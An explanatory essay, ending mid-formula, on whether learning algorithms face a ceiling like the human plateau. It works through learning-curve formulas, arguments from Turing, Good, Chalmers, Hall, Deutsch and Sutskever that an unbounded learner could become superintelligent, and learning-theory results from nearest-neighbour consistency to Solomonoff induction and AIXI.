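# Whether intelligence has a ceiling: the human plateau and the case for unbounded learning algorithms

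## Learning curves, plateaus and ceilings

A learning algorithm is a procedure for getting better at a task through experience. Brains run such procedures, and engineers write others to train computer programs. Some people expect that a learning algorithm whose performance never stopped rising with experience would eventually produce superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human experts, and groups of them, across nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that an artificial intelligence (AI) that could learn on the job as people do, and could pool what all its copies learned, might soon amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithm again.

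The main objection starts from human beings, who were until recently the best general learners known. They learn all their lives but plateau at a modest level. Reaction Wheel's blog essay *The Prospect of AGI* (2025) points out that many celebrated geniuses do their best work young and do not become more brilliant as their knowledge grows. It adds that people today know far more than people did 3,000 years ago but think no better. If people plateau, an artificial learner might too. The strength of this inference depends on what exactly plateaus in people, and why.

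### The learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Histories of the subject usually begin with the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Engineers found the same kind of curve in manufacturing. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) recounts how T. Wright noticed in 1936 that each doubling of an aircraft factory's total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction.

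These curves do not all measure the same thing. Ebbinghaus tested people on the syllables they had practised, whereas machine learning researchers usually test a program on examples that were not in its training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) stresses this difference. The horizontal axis can show hours of practice, training examples, or passes over the same examples, and one learner's curve may have a different shape for each.

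For machines, a power law with a floor often fits the measurements well:

error = E + A·n^(−α)

Here n is the amount of experience, such as the number of training examples. E is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect learner because the available information does not fully determine the outcome. A is the error that experience can still remove when n equals 1, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how fast that removable error shrinks. Suppose a program learns to read handwritten postcodes, and even a perfect reader would get 5 percent of them wrong because of smudged ink. Then E is 5 percent. If A is 40 percentage points and α is 0.5, the removable error starts at 40 percentage points and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

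| Examples (n) | Removable error (points) | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 4 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 5.04% |

The program's error keeps falling but never gets below 5 percent, which is the best anyone could do on this task. A cruder program that looks only at how much ink each digit contains can also keep improving with more examples, but toward a floor far above 5 percent, because a 6 and a 9 contain about the same amount of ink. Statisticians call the difference between the two floors approximation error. If G is that difference, the formula becomes error = E + G + A·n^(−α). Both programs improve forever, but only the first, for which G is zero, is an unbounded learner, meaning one whose performance keeps rising with no ceiling short of the best possible.

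Fitting the formula to a measured curve gives only the sum of E and G, so a floor in the data could come from the task or the learner. Researchers also seldom see the floor. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) traced curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found none that had reached the irreducible error. It could confirm the existence of such a floor only on toy problems.

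Their exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, according to Viering and Loog. To halve its removable error, a learner needs about seven times as many examples at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as many at 0.07. The formula is only a good default. In one comparison across 121 datasets, an exponential curve fit best in 64 cases and the power law with a floor in 13. Some learners even get worse with more data.

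### Plateaus and ceilings

A plateau is a stretch of a learning curve where more experience brings little or no gain, and it may be temporary. A ceiling is a level that a given learner, or any learner, cannot pass however long it learns. The two look alike to an observer while the learner is on a plateau, and psychologists have argued for well over a century about which one they were seeing. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a review of that dispute, distinguishes real limits on performance from "spurious limits" because the two call for different remedies.

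In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter published measurements of people learning the telegraphic code. Progress stalled while the learners reorganised the skill, moving from letters to words and then to phrases. Later work on individuals found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022), a person on a plateau has often mastered a strategy that works but is not the best one, and switching to a better one may make performance worse at first. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* uses those dips to identify when people are trying new methods.

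Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can stall for much longer. In grokking, a network's error on new examples can stay flat for a hundred or even a thousand times as long as the first phase of learning took, then drop abruptly to almost zero. So a long plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling.

Clarke and Hunt show how to fit a curve to repeated measurements of a person's behaviour and estimate a starting point, a rate of change and an asymptote (the level the curve approaches). But the estimate holds only as long as the person keeps to the same method. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* makes this point and uses a firmer standard, a known optimum, where one exists. Some chess endgames have a known optimum, and even very strong players are more likely to blunder in them when a position has few good moves and many bad ones. The game therefore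 still allows better play than theirs, whatever limits these players.

### Bounded and open-ended scales

A scale can by itself create the appearance of a plateau. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so an improving learner's curve must flatten as it nears that limit. The Elo rating, used in chess and many other competitions, has no maximum. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten games for every one they lose, leaving draws aside. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

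If a player starts 400 Elo points above a fixed opponent and gains 400 points a year, her share of wins against that opponent rises from 90.9 percent to 99.0 percent in the first year and to 99.9 percent in the second. Her win percentage has almost stopped rising, even though her Elo rating is still climbing at the same rate.

Scores on an open-ended scale can keep rising, but they can also level off. If an opponent can occasionally draw even against perfect play, for example, the perfect player's rating has a finite limit. A steady rise also does not show that the gains matter. Reducing the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand matters little in a friendly game but a great deal in landing aircraft.

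AI researchers constantly face this problem because models keep reaching the top scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) excludes every question that the three strongest models all answer correctly and estimates ability from the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one open-ended index using item-response theory, which estimates question difficulty and respondent ability together. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Globaia's chart of Epoch's figures shows the highest score rising from 122 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2).

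The drawback of such an index is that a point on it has no everyday meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with the approach of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for them. This measure is easier to interpret, but it makes combining many kinds of test harder.

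The horizontal axis can mislead too. On a linear axis, the line between the last two rows of the postcode table looks flat. Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the number of examples, because a linear axis can hide small but real gains. Pass marks exaggerate gains instead, because a learner that improves smoothly appears to leap when it crosses the mark. Novikov cites evidence that this explains much of the apparent suddenness of one case of "emergent" ability in AI.

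### How high superintelligence lies

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its yardstick is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it excels at only one game. The report uses "human-level" AI to mean AI that roughly matches the median person, so a system that only matches experts falls well above human-level AI and well below superintelligence.

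Breadth is thus part of the definition, and an unbounded learner on one narrow task could reach perfection there without coming close to superintelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether any learner could have "universality", meaning enough learning ability to improve itself without limit, and tried to separate this from the learner's speed. A program of human ability that ran a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a person could not.

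### Three meanings of "the human plateau"

People who appeal to the human plateau may have quite different observations in mind.

People who talk about a plateau often mean that one person's skill stops improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* asks why doctors improve so little after their second year, and why writers well short of Shakespeare's level do not keep getting better. This is the ordinary learning curve, which plots performance against practice. Most of the direct evidence is about this curve, as are claims about practice, missing feedback and interference (when learning one thing damages the memory or learning of another).

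Adults keep gathering knowledge, but their general capacity to reason and to learn new things also stops growing after they mature. Reaction Wheel's remark that geniuses do not become greater geniuses with age is about this plateau. A curve of ability against age is harder to interpret than a practice curve because it combines the effects of learning, growth and decline. Claims about plasticity, the brain's capacity to change in response to new experience, mainly concern adult ability, though lost plasticity may also limit a particular skill.

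A plateau can also describe the whole species. All human beings fall within a limited range of ability, and if Reaction Wheel is right, that range has not moved in thousands of years. The range is a spread of abilities across people who have each been learning since birth, not a single learning curve. Hall sets out a sceptical argument of this kind, that every other animal that learns has a clear ceiling on the concepts it can form and humans are animals too, but rejects its conclusion. Claims about the brain's size, speed and energy supply concern the species range, as does the question of whether AI systems will stop near the human level. Claims about groups concern whether people can get beyond that range together, since a group can keep what its members learned after they die.

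Evidence for one of these plateaus is not necessarily evidence for another. A doctor who stops improving in her second year may have learned all she can from the feedback that medical practice provides. Her plateau would then give no reason to think that humans are near the limit of what any learner could achieve.

### Four accounts of the plateau

According to the hardware account, people level off because the brain is small, slow and short of energy. According to the design account, they level off because of how the brain learns, forgets and loses plasticity. According to the data account, they run out of useful experience, teaching and feedback. According to the task account, many tasks leave little room for better performance.

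Each account concerns a different part of the formula. If the task account is right, skilled people have already come close to E. If the hardware or design account is right, the gap G is large, and people are approaching a floor that a bigger or differently built learner would not have. Forgetting alone can produce such a floor. In a simple model that Novikov analyses, a learner that is three times as likely to master an unfamiliar situation as to forget a familiar one levels off at 75 percent mastery. If the data account is right, n has effectively stopped growing, and error would start falling again with better experience.

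More than one of these can be true, even of the same skill. The shape of a curve is rarely enough to tell them apart, because quite different mechanisms can generate curves that are indistinguishable in practice, as Novikov shows. Better evidence comes from changing one thing, such as the size of the learner or the quality of its feedback, and seeing whether the plateau moves.

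## The argument that a learner without a ceiling becomes superintelligent

People who expect an unbounded learner to become superintelligent often reason from the human child. A newborn can do almost nothing, yet may grow up to be a surgeon or a physicist, so one kind of learner can master very different subjects. But people think slowly and die after a few decades, and their children have to start again. If a machine learned as well as a child, its owners could run it faster than a brain, keep it running for centuries, or make thousands of copies and combine what they learned. Unless the best human experts are already near the highest level any mind could reach, the machine would pass them and keep improving.

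The argument has four premises:

1. Someone can build a learner that can take up nearly any cognitive task and whose performance keeps rising with experience.
2. This learner can get far more experience than any human being, because it can run faster, run longer or learn in many copies at once.
3. Its learning curve rises steeply enough for the extra experience to make a large difference.
4. No ceiling, either of the learner or of the tasks, lies near the level of the best human experts and groups of them.

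If all four are true, the learner can become superintelligent.

### From the child machine to the intelligence explosion

The idea of such a learner goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human adult in conversation. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody could expect the first version to be right, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can look for its cause. He saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach very slowly, since each carries so little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in a language.

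Turing meant this education to reach the adult human level, but he also asked whether a machine's mind could be "supercritical", like a pile of uranium large enough to sustain a chain reaction. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds it produces more, and may grow into a whole theory.

Such a threshold would matter because a small difference in ability could determine whether a mind eventually runs out of ideas or never does. If each idea leads on average to 0.9 further ideas, the expected total from one idea is ten, counting itself. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 or more it has no limit. Turing did not regard the chain-reaction analogy as a convincing argument, but a year later he thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser,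 *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how a child machine might become superintelligent. He expected the hardest step to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because the ancestors of babies had evolved for billions of years and had been human for only about the last million. He thought a machine baby would cost many times as much as the machine lizard, but a machine baby Newton would cost only a little more than an ordinary machine baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it about its own workings, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

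Good also anticipated that machines would pool their knowledge, exchanging information so much faster than a human committee can talk that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He admitted that machines might never rise above uninspired work, but he thought there was probably no such ceiling. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's 1965 article gave the argument its best-known form, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). An "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In this version, machines improve through redesign rather than through experience, as a learner ordinarily would.

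Chalmers connects the two with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain, does not obviously qualify either, because a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning probably qualifies, since engineers could extend the learning process, which moves a learner further along its curve, or improve the learning algorithm, which gives it a new curve.

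Chalmers's argument that redesign would end in superintelligence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth would be nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original, on whatever scale makes such multiples meaningful. Without the thesis, a system could improve itself forever and still have a low ceiling. If the gains halved each generation, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, every generation would improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original.

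Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects gains to grow, if anything. He argues that the modest gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2022) replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also concerns design skill rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad's objection is strong against a long chain of redesigns, but weaker against the case for a learner that keeps the same algorithm and accumulates experience.

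### Hall's universality

By 2007 some AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself indefinitely. Programmers had tried for half a century to build such a machine, and every attempt had stalled at a low level. Hall asked whether those programs had all fallen short of a threshold.

Computers have a threshold of this kind. A machine can run any program that another computer can run if it has a few basic operations and enough memory, but not otherwise. Hall's universality would be the counterpart for learning. Human-level intelligence might not reach it. If people could build an AI exactly as intelligent as themselves, that AI could build another just as intelligent, and so on forever, without any of them producing a more intelligent one.

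One of Hall's arguments for universality starts from evolution. Evolution searches for useful changes to living things, and each new part multiplies the number of possible changes. On this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, just as AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s stalled when their searches grew too large. But it produced animals and people, so Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might adapt it. However, evolution also had billions of years and vast populations, so its success need not depend on a technique that would let a computer do the same with modest resources. Hall says that the argument does not directly imply that people are universal learners.

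Hall's argument from human uniqueness compares people with their close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about five million years ago and still have almost the same genes. Yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born in eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than ours, but Hall says their technology stayed nearly the same for 100,000 years. He thinks only a difference in kind can explain such different results, and that a general, unlimited learning ability would fit.

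A more modest ability would also explain why modern humans' technology accumulates. They may merely have been the first to gain knowledge faster than they lost it between generations, which would be enough even if each person could learn only a limited range of things.

Hall also appeals to experience. Many people feel that they could learn anything given enough time and attention. This feeling could be an illusion, since people would not notice ideas that they are unable to form. Hall replies that people do get around some limits they know about. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians learn to predict its properties and find this easier with practice. He concedes that many people reach a point in mathematics or music where they stop making progress, but he points to polymaths such as Leibniz and von Neumann, who seemed to have no trouble with any field. Still, learning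 many human subjects easily is far from being able to learn every possible subject.

This argument does not concern speed. Hall's example of a mind a thousand times faster than a person's comes from his prediction that machines would reach that speed, at the same cost, ten years after the first human-level AI. Such a program could complete a college course in ten minutes and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. Hall also says it could read an average book in one second, but at a thousand times human speed, a book that takes a person six hours would take about 20 seconds. As Hall admits, it is hard to think of such a program as no more powerful than a person, even if its speed puts no new ideas within its reach.

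Hall suspected that the threshold might lie just above the average person's intelligence. He suggested that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wondered whether a sped-up mind with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself explosively. This is close to Turing's distinction between subcritical and supercritical minds, and has equally little direct evidence. Hall also noted that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

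### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people have already crossed a threshold and can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* summarises this claim from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In his view, an AI would be another such "universal explainer", with no qualitative advantage over people.

Deutsch gave his reasons to Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*. He argued that the brain can run any computer program, given enough time and memory. Speed and memory are therefore its only hardware limits, and people could extend both with whatever technology the AI uses. Patel asked whether Americans who cannot add up a bank deposit slip, more than a fifth of adults by Patel's figures, could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is software, such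 as the culture and interests they have acquired. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, and Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing might explain it. His theory is difficult to test if he can always appeal to an unknown feature of upbringing.

Even if Deutsch is right about the hardware, being able to run a program is different from being able to learn it. He thinks an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. But no amount of experience will give an ape such a mind. An ape's brain may be a universal computer even though there is a limit to what the ape can learn, and the same could be true of humans, with a higher limit.

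### Sutskever's fast learner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made a more recent version of the argument in November 2025. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that a human being is not an "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

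Sutskever treats people as proof that such a learner is possible. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. Evolution may explain much of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which their ancestors never needed. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning than the AI models of 2025, and that engineers can find it. Finding it might be harder than it looks if neurons do more computation than researchers think. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, in 5 to 20 years.

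Patel raised the argument, described earlier, that copies pooling what they learn would amount to a superintelligence. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, though he could not tell how rapid. Later in the conversation he predicted diminishing returns from identical copies, because research benefits from people who think differently. He also expected companies to specialise, since a firm that had spent heavily on learning one field would have an advantage there, and others would not want to spend as much to catch up. Patel objected that a single company could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently.

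Pooling can broaden a model's knowledge or improve its skill in one field. Merging a lawyer's knowledge with a doctor's gives the model breadth that no person has, but it may still be no better at law than a good lawyer. To become far better at law, the model would have to combine the experience of many copies that practise it, or find something in medicine that improves its legal work. A thousand copies could gather a thousand careers' worth of legal experience. How much this helps depends on how much more experience still improves performance after the first career.

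### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who call a learner unbounded may mean that it has no final level of performance, that it can learn any subject, or that it can improve itself without limit. A learner can have one of these properties without the others. The postcode program whose error falls toward the lowest possible level has no final level of its own, but it will never learn French. A person who could understand any subject might still stop getting better at the violin. A program might be able to learn every subject but be unable to design a better program.

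| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. The learner can exist | No final level of performance, and almost no subject out of reach |
| 2. It can get far more experience | None of the three |
| 3. Its curve is steep enough | None of the three, though self-improvement could make the curve steeper |
| 4. No ceiling lies near the human level | No final level of performance near the human one |

The argument therefore doesn't require unlimited self-improvement. Self-improvement would help, because a better algorithm can learn more from each example, but a fixed algorithm with a good enough learning curve would be sufficient. The learner also doesn't need to be strictly unbounded. A learner with a ceiling far above the best human groups would still become superintelligent if it came close to that ceiling.

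Much of the support for the argument covers only part of what the premises require. For instance, Deutsch's universal explainers could learn any subject. This supports the breadth in premise 1 but does not imply that anyone's performance keeps rising.

### Which premises carry the weight

The argument is valid if the premises hold for nearly all cognitive tasks and the experience in premise 2 is enough for the curve in premise 3. The formula for a learning curve makes this exact. Suppose the best group of human experts has an error rate of H on some task. A learner with error E + G + A·n^(−α) does better than they do once

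n > (A / (H − E − G))^(1/α)

where G is again the gap between the learner's own floor and the irreducible error E. The expression makes sense only if E + G is lower than H, so that the learner's floor lies below the human error rate. This is premise 4 in its weakest form. Premises 2 and 3 together say that the learner can get that many examples.

Even when a program has no ceiling short of perfection, the number of examples it needs to overtake people depends heavily on the exponent α. In the earlier postcode example, E is 5 percent, G is zero and A is 40 percentage points. Suppose the best human readers get 6 percent wrong. With an exponent of 0.5, the program overtakes them after 1,600 examples. With 0.35, it needs about 38,000. With 0.07, the lowest exponent among the measured curves above, it needs nearly 10^23, which would take more than two million years at a billion examples a second.

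More speed or more copies may therefore achieve little. A thousand times as much experience cuts the removable error by about 91 percent when the exponent is 0.35, but by only 38 percent when it is 0.07.

Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He takes this as evidence that intelligence grows slowly. But the survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating. A linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the expected ratio of wins to losses, so the same data can look like slow or fast progress. Whether premise 3 holds depends on which gains matter, and that varies from task to task.

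Premise 2 is the safest. Turing pointed out in 1950 that the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and anyone can copy a program. The premise's weak point is that faster thinking does not always bring more experience, since a doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for patients to recover.

Chalmers supports premise 4 by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that the human brain marks the limit for all learners. It is a weaker reason to doubt that people have reached the limit on particular tasks, since they can play noughts and crosses perfectly without being anywhere near the limit of intelligence.

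Premise 1 may be the hardest to establish, because the usual evidence for it is human beings. Humans show that one learner can take up many subjects, but their performance levels off, so they aren't an example of a learner that keeps improving. Hall looks for support in Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can fully implement but that programs can approximate more and more closely.

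## What learning theory proves about such learners

Humans may stop improving as they learn, but learning theory has examples of learners that don't. Statisticians have proved that certain algorithms approach the lowest possible error on every source of data, a property called universal consistency. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) gives general conditions for this property and shows that a very simple method can meet them. Learners that are unbounded in this sense have therefore existed for almost fifty years, but none is close to superintelligent.

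### Universal consistency

The simple method is the nearest-neighbour rule. To label a new handwritten digit, a program finds the k stored digits that look most like it and takes a majority vote among their labels. If k is 1, it copies the label of the closest match. If the digit is ambiguous, the closest match may carry the less likely label, so the program's error can settle at up to twice the irreducible error E. In the postcode example, where E was 5 percent, the error could stay near 10 percent forever. A larger fixed k usually narrows the gap between the program's error and E without closing it.

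The gap closes if k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly. Suppose k is the square root of n. With 10,000 examples the program uses 100 neighbours, and with a million it uses 1,000. The additional votes average out the noise. The neighbours also shrink from 1 percent of the stored examples to 0.1 percent, so they resemble the new case more closely. G in the formula for the learning curve goes to zero whatever the source.

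The guarantee requires that a fixed, finite list of measurements describe each case and that the labeled examples come independently from one unchanging source. It applies only in the limit, as the number of examples grows without bound, so the error may rise for a while as examples are added.

The rule has no ceiling, and it has some breadth because anyone can apply it to any sorting task of this kind. But its curve is not steep enough to satisfy premise 3 of the argument for superintelligence. A grid of 16 by 16 black or white pixels allows about 10^77 patterns. If the label of each pattern had nothing to do with the labels of similar ones, the program would have to store nearly every pattern. It can read digits only because a slightly altered 6 is usually still a 6.

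### Why nobody can guarantee a speed

Suppose a source produces a billion equally likely cases, each labeled by a coin toss. A predictor with the full list of labels would make no mistakes. A learner given a million examples has seen at most 0.1 percent of the cases and can only guess the rest, so its error is about 49.95 percent. After ten billion examples its error would be about 0.002 percent, but if the source had a trillion cases, it would still have to guess at least 99 percent of them. No algorithm is therefore guaranteed to do well on every source after a million examples, or after any other fixed number.

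Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no learning rule learns every source at a respectable rate, even if the rate can differ from source to source. For any learning rule and any sequence of numbers that shrinks toward zero, however slowly, there is a source on which the rule's error, above the irreducible part, exceeds the corresponding number at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that this source stays the same for every sample size, whereas the coin-toss source had to grow with the sample. One way to build such a source is to give it infinitely many cases, each rarer than the last, whose probabilities fall so slowly that unseen cases always make up a large enough share of the total probability.

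For example, the schedule might allow 6 percentage points of excess error at a thousand examples and halve that allowance each time the number of examples is squared. It would allow 3 points at a million examples, 1.5 at a trillion and 0.75 at 10^24. On some source, the learner misses even these targets infinitely often, and the theorem also holds for far slower schedules.

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, conclude that no rule can approach the best possible error at a specified rate on all data sources, so any guarantee about how fast a rule learns requires an assumption about the source.

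### How much an assumption helps

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that may assume the correct labelling rule belongs to a known collection of candidates. It proves that, for every nontrivial collection, the best achievable learning speed is exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow.

If the collection of candidates is finite, the chance that a wrong one still fits all the examples falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and every wrong one mislabels at least 10 percent of cases. A wrong candidate then has at most a 90 percent chance of labeling each example correctly. The chance that at least one wrong candidate labels 100 examples correctly is below 3 percent, and for 200 examples it is below one in a million.

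Linear learning is slower. A learner inferring an exam's pass mark from students' scores and results can only narrow the interval between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one. Doubling the number of results roughly halves the expected error. If the collection contains every possible rule, the learner has assumed nothing, and Devroye's result applies.

Bousquet and colleagues use a game to decide which learning speed a collection of rules allows. An examiner asks a question, hears the learner's answer and declares the opposite to be correct. If the examiner can continue forever while at least one candidate rule still fits the answers so far, exponential speed is impossible. For example, if scores can take any fractional value, an examiner hiding a pass mark between 40 and 60 can ask about 50, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. If the examiner can also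 ask ever larger batches of questions, with every combination of answers still possible, learning may be arbitrarily slow.

These speeds describe only the eventual shape of the learning curve. A billion coin tosses have a finite number of possible outcomes, so learning them counts as exponentially fast, even though the learner is still close to chance after a million examples.

The 2020 theorem also assumes data without noise. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) removed this assumption and found that excess error can shrink at four speeds: exponential, nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. They measure excess error against the best rule in the collection, so a learner restricted to a poor collection still has a gap G.

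The exponents measured on real AI tasks, from 0.07 to 0.35, are lower than the 0.5 of a 1/√n rate. If such a low exponent persisted forever in Hanneke and Moran's setting, either a better algorithm would exist or the problem would belong to the arbitrarily slow group. But a measured curve covers a limited range, and many AI tasks involve more than choosing between two labels, so nobody can tell from the measurements which case applies.

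### What a small exponent costs

When the removable error is proportional to n^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

| Exponent α | Data needed to halve the removable error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

If a doctor's avoidable diagnostic errors fell as a power law in experience with an exponent of 0.05, the doctor would need a million careers to halve the errors left after one career, and a trillion to cut them to a quarter. Such a learner has no ceiling, but it improves so slowly that any observer would think it had stopped learning.

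Fast growth in experience can partly offset this. If experience grew tenfold every year, the removable error would halve about every three years at an exponent of 0.1 and every six years at 0.05. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms, is growing at roughly that rate. They are less sure how fast the supply of data can grow.

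### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a far more efficient learner in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence by taking a weighted vote among all the computer programs that could have produced the symbols so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number is probably 4, but it would be 5 if the builder had used 1 followed by the primes. If a program for ordinary counting were ten bits shorter than one for the primes, Solomonoff's method would favour 4 over 5 by 1,024 to 1. If the next house turned out to be number 5, the method would rule out the counting program.

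The method makes few errors. If the shortest program that describes the source is K bits long, the squared errors of the predicted probabilities add up to at most roughly K·ln 2, even over an infinite sequence, according to *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011). For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the total number of wrong predictions to about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most about 1,400 wrong predictions.

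Every mistake eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and is never eliminated, so the total weight can halve at most 1,000 times, and the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes. This limit is lower than the one from the general formula, which also covers random sources.

Since the number of mistakes is finite, the average error over n predictions falls at least as fast as 1/n. This does not contradict Devroye's theorem, because Solomonoff's method assumes that some finite program describes the source, and no finite program describes a source with infinitely many unrelated coin tosses.

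### The price of incomputability

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. It would have to determine which programs eventually produce the observed sequence, and no algorithm can do this for every program. A computer can only estimate the result, and it can improve the estimate by running more programs for longer.

A better-designed program could not escape this problem. For any program that always produces a prediction, a second program could run it, note which of two symbols it expected next, and output the other. The predictor would be wrong every time, even though the program generating the sequence would be only slightly longer than the predictor. Hall notes that Solomonoff's method can be complete, meaning it can find any regularity, only because it is incomputable.

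No computer program is an unbounded learner on every computable sequence. The nearest-neighbour rule can be universally consistent only because its guarantee is limited to independent examples from an unchanging source. But the impossibility result implies little about ordinary tasks, because the sequence that defeats a predictor depends on a running copy of that predictor or something equivalent. The weather does not depend on such a copy, though an opponent's moves in a game might.

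Hall argues that no theorem can show that all learners stop at a fixed level, because ever better approximations to Solomonoff's ideal are possible. He is probably right about a fixed level, but the approximations can take an enormous amount of computation. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* describes one approach, Levin's universal search, which gives shorter programs more of the computer's time. There are about 10^30 programs that are exactly 100 bits long. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to test them all, and each extra bit would double the time.

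### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

Intelligence requires acting as well as predicting. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, extended Solomonoff's method to an ideal agent called AIXI. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when what it might learn is worth the reward it gives up, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

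Hutter and Shane Legg, another of the co-authors, used the same idea to define a measure of intelligence:

score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

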